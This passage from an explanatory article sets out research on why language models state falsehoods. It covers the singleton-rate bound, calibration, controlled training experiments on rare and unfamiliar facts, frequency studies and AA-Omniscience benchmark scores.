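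Adding the two parts gives the inequality. Three models asked for the birthday of one person, with one right date and 364 wrong ones, show how its terms behave:

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Guaranteed minimum for err | Real err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all 365 dates | 50% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Everything on one wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Everything on the right date | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |

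In the first row, the bound is almost exact. In the second, the model is always wrong, but δ is so large that the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Poor calibration therefore lets a model without the relevant facts avoid errors, but doesn't ensure that it will.

Given the inequality, we can explain why models write falsehoods by explaining why a classifier would fail to recognise them. One reason is a poor model, such as the trigram model that couldn't distinguish "her mind" from "his mind". Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Other questions, such as the contents of an encrypted message, are too hard for any known method. A better model wouldn't help with the birthday of someone not mentioned in the corpus, because the information is missing.

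### Why training keeps δ small

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast gave a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements. Among all statements to which a calibrated model gives the probability z, the average probability in true text is also z. The 2025 proof uses only δ, a much weaker measure of calibration that compares the model with true text at a single threshold. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability has a δ of 0, so a small δ doesn't require a good model.

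The cross-entropy loss keeps δ small because a large δ would leave an easy improvement unused. Suppose that a program multiplies the probabilities of all accepted statements by a factor s, then rescales everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss on true text changes from L to

L(s) = L − p(A) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. Unless δ is 0, changing s slightly in one direction lowers the loss. For example, if a model writes accepted statements 80% of the time but they make up 70% of true text, δ is 0.1. Setting s to 0.58 brings the model's share down to 70% and lowers the average loss by 0.028 per statement. Training that can make such a simple adjustment should therefore leave δ close to 0.

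This argument holds even if the model is not the best possible one, and even if it doesn't predict one word at a time. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be expressed as a set of next-word probabilities with the same total loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the errors come from fitting the distribution of text, although a model's architecture can add others.

However, low loss alone does not force a model to make errors. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model, so it states falsehoods less than 1% of the time. Its loss on a document is at most log 100, or 4.6, higher than the ordinary model's, which is small for a long document whose total loss may be in the thousands. But this model is not calibrated, because it writes "yay" far more often than the word appears in true text,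 and training would quickly shift the probability back.

There is good evidence that base models are calibrated when they give short answers. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that its probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but matched it less well afterwards. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended such tests to open questions in trivia and mathematics. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

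Their explanation resembles the rescaling argument but adds a condition. To lower its confidence in an answer, a network has to change the probability of the first word before it has written the answer, so it must be able to predict from the question which answers it is likely to give. This is easy for a question about the capital of France but not for one that requires a long calculation. Base models did become miscalibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of models, fine-tuning on examples, which still uses the cross-entropy loss, preserved calibration fairly well, but training on preferences did not.

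Long texts are a problem for the same reason. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of models' own text, which measures how uncertain their predictions are, with their loss on human text. The two are equal in a calibrated model. In base models the entropy was higher, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Larger models did little better on encyclopedia articles and stories. At a typical rate of improvement, reducing the gap to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. This gap differs from δ, but it suggests that δ may not be small for long outputs. That would weaken the guarantee without making the text more accurate, since Cao and colleagues associate rising entropy with more errors.

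### The theorem for arbitrary facts

Kalai and colleagues apply the inequality to what they call arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday. Each question about such a fact has a set of equally likely answers, and the correct one is chosen at random, independently of all other questions. The training text gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", which always counts as valid.

If the training text never answers the question about a certain person, the trained model cannot depend on that person's birthday. One can therefore imagine that chance picks the date only after training is over. Suppose that the model, used as a classifier, accepts k of the 365 dates. It rejects the right date with probability 1 − k/365, and on average it accepts a share k/365 of the wrong ones. Right and wrong dates each make up half of the test, so the expected error is

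½ × (1 − k/365) + ½ × k/365 = ½

whatever k is. No way of choosing which dates to accept does better than a coin toss. On average, err_iiv is therefore at least half of the missing mass. Doubling it, as the inequality does, gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

The full theorem accounts for chance in both the dates and the training text. For N training statements, a singleton rate sr and any learning method, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

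err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". For birthdays this term is 2/364, about half a percentage point, where the 2024 theorem subtracted 82 points.

The third term decides whether the guarantee has any content. Kalai and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound by describing a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training text. For other questions, it says "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 99% probability, its error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N if all questions have the same number of wrong answers. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of 0, the two bounds are:

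| Training statements | Third term, in percentage points | Minimum error rate of any such model | Maximum error rate of the memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 242 | none | 61.1% |
| 100,000 | 33 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With 1,000 statements, the lower bound on the error rate is minus 222%, so it guarantees nothing, but a model trained on so few statements could still be inaccurate. Much of the third term comes from loose steps in the proof, and the Good–Turing estimate is already reliable to within 0.6 points at a million statements. With a hundred million statements or more, the two bounds are nearly equal, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate from these assumptions.

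More statements shrink the third term but don't necessarily lower the singleton rate. Cao and colleagues calculate that if the frequency of the item at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, the share of observations that are singletons is proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of observations. They measured an α of 1.11 for the words in a collection of stories and 1.5 for computer code. With ten times as much data, the singleton share would fall by about a fifth in the first case and by more than half in the second. When α is close to 1, the share hardly falls at all, because a larger sample keeps turning up new rare items. These measurements are for words. Facts may plausibly be distributed in a similar way, but Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

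### Facts that follow a rule

Almost none of the true inequalities like 572 < 120,523 appear in any corpus, so the missing mass for such statements is close to 100%. A model can still get them right, because once it has learned to compare numbers it can recognise valid inequalities it has never seen. Its err_iiv is then close to 0, and the bound no longer implies that it must make errors. Kalai and Vempala therefore write that there is no statistical reason for a model to err on systematic facts.

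Many facts are partly predictable. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model can learn their habits. But a partial clue can still leave a model likely to guess wrong. If it knew only that someone's birthday fell in a particular 30-day month, a random guess within that month would be wrong 97% of the time. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) includes this distinction in its theory, dividing information about the world into transferable rules and atomic facts, which a model has to learn one by one.

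The number of possible answers matters too. On a true-or-false question, a guess is right half the time. Each valid answer also has only one corresponding error, so the term |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the general inequality guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues instead use a separate formula for multiple-choice questions, which also applies to trigram models.

References to books and articles are a test of the theory, because models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala argue that the missing mass for references should be low because publications turn up in other papers' bibliographies, on their authors' websites and in several indexes, so few appear only once. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain invented references, and they suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. Smith and colleagues found that larger models were better at recalling real publications, which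 fits that suggestion.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) attributes errors about people or things absent from the training text to missing coverage, and errors about those present to imperfect recall. If a model has B bits of memory for M unrelated facts, each with K equally likely answers, it cannot recall all of them when B/M < log₂ K. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so a model with 5 bits per person must get some birthdays wrong even if it has read them all. In experiments, adding unrelated facts raised recall errors, but the rise came later when the model had more trainable weights or the facts had a common structure. Answers about people or things absent from the training text stayed near chance. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) also studies limited memory, in a closed world where errors don't depend on calibration shifting probability to unseen facts.

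### How far the other assumptions hold

The 2025 theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording. Real text can state the same birthday in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to cause more errors, though they don't prove it. The 2024 theorem allows any number of wordings because it measures calibration over facts instead of strings of words. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this kind of calibration may be infeasible to measure in a real model.

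Both theorems also assume that training statements are independent draws, but websites copy from one another. Suppose that 200,000 people each have one obituary, and a second website reprints all of them. The corpus then contains no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass falls to zero, even though the corpus covers no more people than before. Developers reduce this distortion by removing many duplicates from training text, but they probably miss reworded reprints.

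The 2025 theorem also assumes that users' questions are distributed like the questions in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher without it. The error rate will be higher than the singleton rate suggests if users ask mainly about obscure people, and lower if they ask mainly about Einstein. Kalai and Vempala note that a model need not invent facts that the prompt contains. They also concede that real documents, which contain several related facts, might make models less prone to error than the simplified documents in their analysis do. The theorems therefore don't set a strict minimum error rate for every use of a real model.

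### Objections

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2024 theorem does not define truth independently of the training text. It counts a statement as true if the source of that text could produce it, and as a hallucination if not. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that could never appear there would count as a hallucination. This matters little for facts like birthdays, but it makes the theorem a poor guide to models that derive new truths, for example in mathematics.

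They also question whether calibration is the real cause. In the same framework, they prove that a model which gives any probability to statements outside its corpus almost certainly states falsehoods, calibrated or not. Few of these unseen statements are true and nothing marks out the ones that are, so whether the model spreads this probability over many statements or puts it all on one, most of it very probably falls on false ones. Suppose at most one in 1,000 unseen statements can be true, and unseen statements make up 20% of a model's output. Then, with 95% probability, at least 19.6% of its output is false. Calibration still matters because it explains why a trained model produces unseen statements and roughly how many. But making a model less calibrated reduces its errors only if it then produces fewer unseen statements.

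In the blog post *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a critic who examined the 2025 paper's abstract and introduction worried that the link between errors in writing and errors in classifying might be trivial, because any language model becomes a classifier once someone sets a threshold. The critic also doubted that purely random facts are the main reason for hallucinations, and asked how the theory deals with limited capacity.

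The proof is short, but its conclusion is no less certain for that. To explain a particular error, the inequality must be combined with a reason why classification fails. For birthdays, that reason is the argument about unseen dates. The doubt about random facts is harder to answer, because the theorem gives a minimum for one kind of error without showing what share of all errors is of that kind. The references suggest that limited capacity can add errors that the singleton rate doesn't predict, which is consistent with a minimum that holds for every learning method.

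The critic also asked newer models the paper's question about Adam Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined to give a date. DeepSeek's current chat model invented one three times in a row, but said it didn't know when the prompt explicitly offered that option. These answers are consistent with the theorem, which concerns models that still match the frequencies of their training text. Text about birthdays usually gives a date, so a model that regularly answers "I don't know" no longer matches those frequencies.

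## What happens when researchers control how often each true fact appears?

The theorem about singletons gives a minimum rate of false output under idealised assumptions. It doesn't show how much false output a model will produce in practice, or how much that would change if the training text repeated its facts more often. Web text is poorly suited to measuring either, because rare facts may differ from common ones in ways other than frequency. Some researchers therefore assemble the training text themselves, so they know which statements are true and control how often each one appears.

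### Film facts in a bigram model

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on bigram models. They took thousands of true facts about films from the database IMDb and wrote each as a chain of six items: an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and its year. They then copied each fact a random number of times, following a Pareto distribution, which gives most facts few copies and a few facts very many. If the smallest possible number is 1, the share of facts with more than x copies is

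1/x^γ

where γ is a setting. At γ = 1, 10% of facts have more than ten copies, and at γ = 2 only 1% do. From this collection they drew 5,000 statements at random to train each model. A lower γ meant more repetition and a lower singleton rate.

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 80%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 45%. This agrees with the theorem, under which that share is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration. The models with the most singletons must therefore have been miscalibrated by at least about 35 percentage points. At that singleton rate, a calibrated model would have been wrong at least about 80% of the time.

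A corpus of two films is enough to show how chaining true facts produces a false one:

- Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya, *Dune: Part Two*, Denis Villeneuve, science fiction, 2024
- Amy Adams, Jeremy Renner, *Arrival*, Denis Villeneuve, science fiction, 2016

A bigram model chooses the year by looking only at the genre, which is the same in both chains. It can therefore start with Chalamet, continue correctly as far as "science fiction" and end with 2016. How often this happens depends on the number of copies:

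| Copies of the *Dune* fact | Copies of the *Arrival* fact | Singleton rate | False output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 50% |

With nine copies of one fact and one of the other, the model begins with Chalamet 90% of the time and writes 2024 90% of the time, so it mismatches them in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of its statements. With 100 copies of each, there are no singletons, but half of the output is still false. A bigram model produces fewer false statements when some facts are much more common than others, and in the Pareto experiments this imbalance changed together with the singleton rate.

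Miao and Kearns give a similar explanation for a result that didn't fit the pattern. When they used a bell-shaped distribution, so that most facts had a similar number of copies, the singleton rate stayed between about 70 and 90%, and its link with false output was much weaker. The film experiments therefore show that changing how often true facts appear changes the rate of false output, but not that singletons alone are responsible.

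### Upweighting

If miscalibration can reduce false output, a developer might introduce some on purpose. Miao and Kearns did this by upweighting, which means repeating a few training examples to make the model overconfident in them. After training each bigram model, they counted some of its 5,000 film statements once more. When they upweighted the first 312, miscalibration rose sharply and false output fell. False output fell most, by up to half, in training sets with many singletons. (According to one passage in the published paper's methods section, false output rises at first, but the graphs show it falling.) Upweighting all 5,000 has no effect, because doubling every count leaves the frequencies unchanged.

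In the two-film corpus, one extra copy of the *Dune* fact lowers false output from 50% to 44%, and eight extra copies lower it to 18%. With eight extra copies, the model writes mostly about *Dune* and nearly always gives 2024 as the year. The overall error rate falls because the model writes less about *Arrival*, but when it does write about that film, it gives the wrong year 90% of the time, up from 50%.

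Extra copies also add no information about films missing from the corpus, so the theorem depends on the singleton rate before upweighting. Upweighting reduces errors by shifting probability from new combinations to statements the model has already seen. This is consistent with Das and Srivastava's argument that miscalibration reduces errors only if the model then produces fewer unseen statements.

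The published version of the study, from February 2026, extends the test to neural networks trained on 10,000 synthetic biographies. In T5-Small, a small network from Google, upweighting 5% of the examples late in training cut false output by about 40%. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, late upweighting raised false output, while early upweighting cut it by 8 to 10%. The 40% reduction therefore applies only to one model and one schedule, and the theorem does not predict which schedule will work for a given network.

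### The conflict with removing duplicates

Developers usually remove duplicates from training text because repetition makes a model more likely to memorise passages and less able to generalise. Miao and Kearns argue that developers may need to rethink aggressive removal, since some repetition reduces false output. They propose repeating a small, chosen set of examples in the last stage of fine-tuning, so a developer could still remove accidental duplicates from the much larger pre-training text first.

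They warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. They compare this with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its features. Their experiments used small models and structured facts, and they don't know whether repetition would help or harm tasks that depend on a rule, such as adding 17 and 38 or counting the Rs in "BLUEBERRY". Copying a known statement is better than guessing, but these tasks require the model to work out a new answer.

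### How a network learns facts over time

A bigram model learns all its facts at once by counting, whereas a neural network learns them gradually. To study this gradual learning, researchers often use a method that Allen-Zhu and Li introduced in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people with random details, such as birth dates, universities and employers, and used sentence templates to write short biographies of them. Because the details are random, a network can reproduce them reliably only if it has learned them from the biographies.

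Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a network with 44 million weights on such biographies and tested it on new wordings. Learning had three phases:

1. The network quickly learned how common each answer was overall, such as what share of people attended each university.
2. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people.
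3. It began to learn which details belonged to which person.

During the plateau, the network assigns each university a probability close to its overall frequency in the text but has not learned which person attended which university. If 100 universities are equally common, its loss on a university is −log(1/100), or about 4.6, the lowest possible without information about individuals. Its guess about a particular person is nearly always wrong, even though its probabilities match the text as a whole.

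During the plateau, the network learns which words to use for its predictions. To predict a person's university, it must use the person's name as well as the words "studied at". When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a network that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter because the network could learn from the frequent cases how to use names, but it then learned about the rare people more slowly. When everyone appeared equally often, the plateau was longer, but the network learned faster afterward. Zucchet and colleagues got better results by starting with a small group of people and later training on everyone equally. Repetition can therefore help a network learn the skill of recall, but the network still needs to see the rarer facts.

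In the third phase, as soon as the network began to learn about people in the training text, it also became overconfident about people who weren't in it. It favoured particular wrong universities instead of spreading its probability over all of them, although with less confidence than it had for people in the text. It would usually have named the wrong university either way, but its probabilities were now a less reliable sign that it was guessing.

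### Fine-tuning on true but unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning examples can contain true facts that a model did not learn in pre-training. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) measured how such examples affect PaLM 2-S, a Google model. The researchers asked the model about each fact using ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unfamiliar. They then varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data, keeping the number of examples the same, and tested the model on other questions.

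The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when its test results were best, it had learned few of them and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy is in per cent. K is the share of all examples that are familiar and that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unfamiliar examples. A model that has learned only familiar examples should score 44.2%, and one that has learned only unfamiliar examples should score 28.6%. Gekhman and colleagues also trained a model only on unfamiliar facts. On the questions the original model had answered most reliably, the trained model scored 95.6% at the best stopping point but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training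 data. Stopping early or removing the unfamiliar examples avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

One possible reason is that such examples teach a model to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model's answers moved towards half B and half C as the subject became less familiar. When a model can't link a question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among such questions, as Zucchet's network did in its first phase. In another test, Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar examples with "I don't know", and that became the model's default answer instead.

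A habit of guessing can explain why a model answers questions it could never answer correctly, but it less easily explains why the model forgets facts it knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the earlier experiment on newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The smallest model's accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. When they fine-tuned the same model only on familiar facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the unfamiliar facts caused the loss rather than fine-tuning itself.

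The researchers then invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names that resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", built from "Bergamo" and "Pasadena", and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With a million invented places, the city-like names lowered its accuracy on known facts by up to 39 percentage points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. The number of facts and the task were the same for both sets, so neither a general habit of guessing nor a shortage of storage explains the difference.

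Kaplan and colleagues attribute it to interference between similar names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between its internal vectors for the two places. In their simplified model, the risk of forgetting a fact grows with

S = Σⱼ ρⱼ²

where ρⱼ is the overlap between its subject and that of new fact j. By this measure, 10,000 new facts with an overlap of 0.2 do as much damage as 40,000 with an overlap of 0.1. In a test with four kinds of invented names, forgetting rose from 2.1 to 10.3 percentage points in the order of their overlap with real cities. The invented facts weren't true, but they contradicted nothing the model had learned, so the errors about Milan did not come from false statements about Milan.

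Researchers disagree about where in the network the damage occurs. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts paid less attention to the name in a question. Keeping the attention layers' output close to its original state reduced the errors. But on questions drawn from Wikipedia, errors fell even though attention to the names dropped further, so reduced attention to names can't be the whole explanation. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar loss of old facts when they fine-tuned a model on facts about new people, but its attention patterns hardly changed. They place the damage in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and store many of the associations between names and facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only those layers reproduced the loss.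 Training only the attention layers avoided it, but that model learned almost none of the new facts, so the comparison doesn't show that training the attention layers is harmless.

The order of the training examples matters too. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, putting a small number of familiar facts at the end of training repaired much of the damage, and worked better than mixing the same facts in throughout. Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier predictions, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts therefore often causes forgetting, but a model can learn such facts without forgetting much.

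### Tests on larger models

Dang and colleagues repeated their main test on a model with 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on four attributes of invented people, and for one attribute they used only people whose details the model had never learned. Compared with a model fine-tuned on facts it had already learned, this model lost 74% of its accuracy on that attribute for people whose details it had learned, but less than 3% on the other attributes. The damage still occurs in larger models, but it is unclear whether it grows or shrinks with size, because the larger models had different training settings from the smaller ones.

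In the first version of their paper, Miao and Kearns also tested Google's Gemini, by putting true statements into its prompt instead of training it. The statements described invented people who found secret messages in caves, and Gemini had to write more of them. False output increased as the singleton rate in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%. But each statement ended in a random 16-byte string that nobody could guess, so almost any statement that Gemini didn't copy would be false. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model copies its prompt rather than how it learns facts from a corpus.

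In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two larger models, gpt-oss-20b and the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the singleton rate in the fine-tuning data from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same. A singleton here was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurred in only one training example.

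With more singletons, both models correctly identified more materials added to the database after the models' original training. In further tests of gpt-oss-20b on materials held back from the same database as the training examples, both correct new answers and false ones increased. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to plausible candidates that the training data neither confirm nor rule out. If a share γ of the candidates a model proposes is true, the model should make γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every false proposal. At γ = 0.25, that is one discovery for every three errors. The theorem about arbitrary facts allows almost no discoveries because a model has no clues to a random birthday, but chemistry has regularities that a model can use.

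A higher singleton rate usually means a greater variety of examples, which could have produced the same result. To rule this out, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and varied only how many of these combinations occurred once. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. This is better evidence for an effect of singletons than the film experiments, although it concerns discoveries rather than false output.

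Training gpt-oss-20b on the same data three or five times in the second stage worsened its calibration at high singleton rates, and extra singletons no longer led to more discoveries. One pass worked best when there were many singletons. Upweighting might likewise suppress correct inferences along with inventions.

The test counted only the exact recorded material as correct, so some of the "false" answers may have been valid alternatives. Its singletons were also groups of related materials rather than individual facts, as in the theorem. Like the other training experiments on models of this size, it changed the frequencies only after the models had learned from a vast amount of other text. To isolate the effect of the singleton rate in pre-training, a developer would have to train several large models from scratch on corpora that differ only in how often they repeat each fact.

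## Do models in public use err more on facts that are rare in text?

Researchers cannot change how often a fact appeared in the training text of a public chatbot that is already trained. Instead, they estimate how often the fact occurs in ordinary text, then check whether models state it correctly.

### Counting documents and page views

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues published *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. The long tail is the set of facts that each appear in only a few documents. They counted the documents in public training corpora that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. If the question was where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that name both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its corpus contained around ten such documents, and more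 than 55% when it contained around 10,000. The counts are approximate because a document can name Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there.

Rare facts can differ from common ones in other ways, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with 4.8 billion weights, after removing the documents relevant to some of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell. This is much stronger evidence that frequency itself matters, because removing the documents made the facts rarer without changing the questions.

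The same year, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues generated about 14,000 questions from a database of facts and measured the popularity of each subject by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose with page views, and larger models outperformed smaller ones mostly on popular subjects. This method also works for models whose developers keep the training text secret. But page views measure how often people read about a subject, so they are a less direct measure of how often it appears in text than a count of documents.

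These models are old, but Uzunoglu and colleagues, summarising studies from 2023 and 2024, write that large differences in accuracy between common and rare facts remained as models grew. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, likewise write that scaling has raised average performance, while failures on rare, specialised and culturally specific knowledge persist.

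A model's accuracy can improve overall while the gap between common and rare facts widens. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method for reducing the risk that a large model reproduces copyrighted text, by keeping its word probabilities close to those of a much smaller model. To test how this affects factual accuracy, the researchers had the combined system write biographies of people from about five frequency bands, from very rarely to very frequently mentioned, and measured the share of claims that were correct. The small model, with 1.8 billion weights, was inaccurate in every band, so it had hardly any gap between them. As the researchers gave the large model, Llama 3.1 70B, more freedom, accuracy rose in every band, but it rose quickly for frequently mentioned people and levelled off much lower for rarely mentioned ones.

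### Facts that were in the text all along

A model may get a rare fact wrong for at least three reasons: the corpus never contained the fact, the model failed to learn it, or the model learned it but failed to produce it. The theorem about singletons concerns the first case. Overshadowing and the reversal curse fall under the other two.

*HALoGEN* split about 150,000 outputs from 14 models into small claims and checked each against a reliable source. Even the best models got up to 86% of their claims wrong, depending on the domain. The paper then sorted the errors by what the training text contained.

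However, finding the correct fact in the corpus rules out only the first explanation. A model with the reversal curse, for example, has learned a fact in one direction but can't recall it in the other. Searching the training text would turn up the fact but wouldn't show whether the model had failed in this way or had never learned the fact at all.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has encoded, meaning stored in its weights, from those it can also recall directly, without first writing out its reasoning. The researchers compared facts from the least viewed 20% of Wikipedia pages in their sample with facts from the most viewed 20%. The models had encoded the rare facts almost as often as the popular ones. Among encoded facts, though, they recalled the rare ones much less often. The researchers conclude that recall is now the main obstacle in leading models,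 and that making models larger won't be enough to remove it.

Researchers had usually explained the link between frequency and error in the 2023 results by limited capacity, with a model running out of room for rare facts. If the facts are instead in the weights, a better way of retrieving them could help without any new text. But even a little-read Wikipedia page is a fairly prominent source. A birthday that appears once, in a local newspaper's obituary, is much rarer, and the Wikipedia result doesn't show whether a model has encoded it.

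These comparisons also do not assume that the corpus is free of errors. Suppose that three web pages give the year a village was founded and one of them is wrong. A model that gives the wrong year may have copied it from that page. For a famous city, thousands of correct pages would outweigh the mistake. Rare facts could therefore have a higher error rate partly because there are fewer correct pages to outweigh a wrong one, and counting the relevant documents would not show which errors were copied.

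Most developers do not disclose their training text, so researchers usually cannot count how often a fact appears in it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about rare knowledge in 22 fields, estimated frequencies from a public corpus instead. The study notes that a developer's mixture of sources may differ from that corpus, and it treats its findings as associations. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment is still unusual because it changed the training text itself.

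### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of specialised knowledge called *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A program generates the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert would be expected to know, such as the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident, since declining is better than being wrong.

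Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers of each kind, the three published measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The index, now called the net score, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model scores zero if it is wrong as often as it is right or if it declines every question. In November 2025, a model that declined every question would have placed fourth of the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested.

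The hallucination rate is the easiest measure to misread. It is the share of false answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It differs from the share of all answers that are false because it leaves out the correct answers.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, and the remaining 9% were partially correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate must therefore be about 12/21, or 57%. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with three models from the first version of the test, with missing figures calculated from the formulas.

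| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half of Fable 5.2's hallucination rate but gave nearly twice as many wrong answers. Haiku often declined to answer, which kept its rate down, but there were also far more answers it didn't know. Fable 5.2 lacked the right answer to only about a fifth of the questions, but it guessed wrongly on 57% of those, or 12% of all questions. The 12% shows how often the model misleads its users, while the 57% is the better guide to what it does when it doesn't know the answer.

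Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much more cautious at its medium setting. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so at most about 4% of all its answers were wrong. Its net score is at most 64, the third-best score on the list, so it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. It must have declined or only partly answered most of the rest. Whether that is better than Fable 5.2's record depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the index, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which is reasonable for a quiz but too lenient on wrong answers when a doctor is checking a dose.

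The best scores have risen a great deal in a year. When Jackson and colleagues published the first results, only three models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. The old and new scores are not directly comparable, because the questions have changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the first version. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, then added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so the comparison, if anything, understates the rise.

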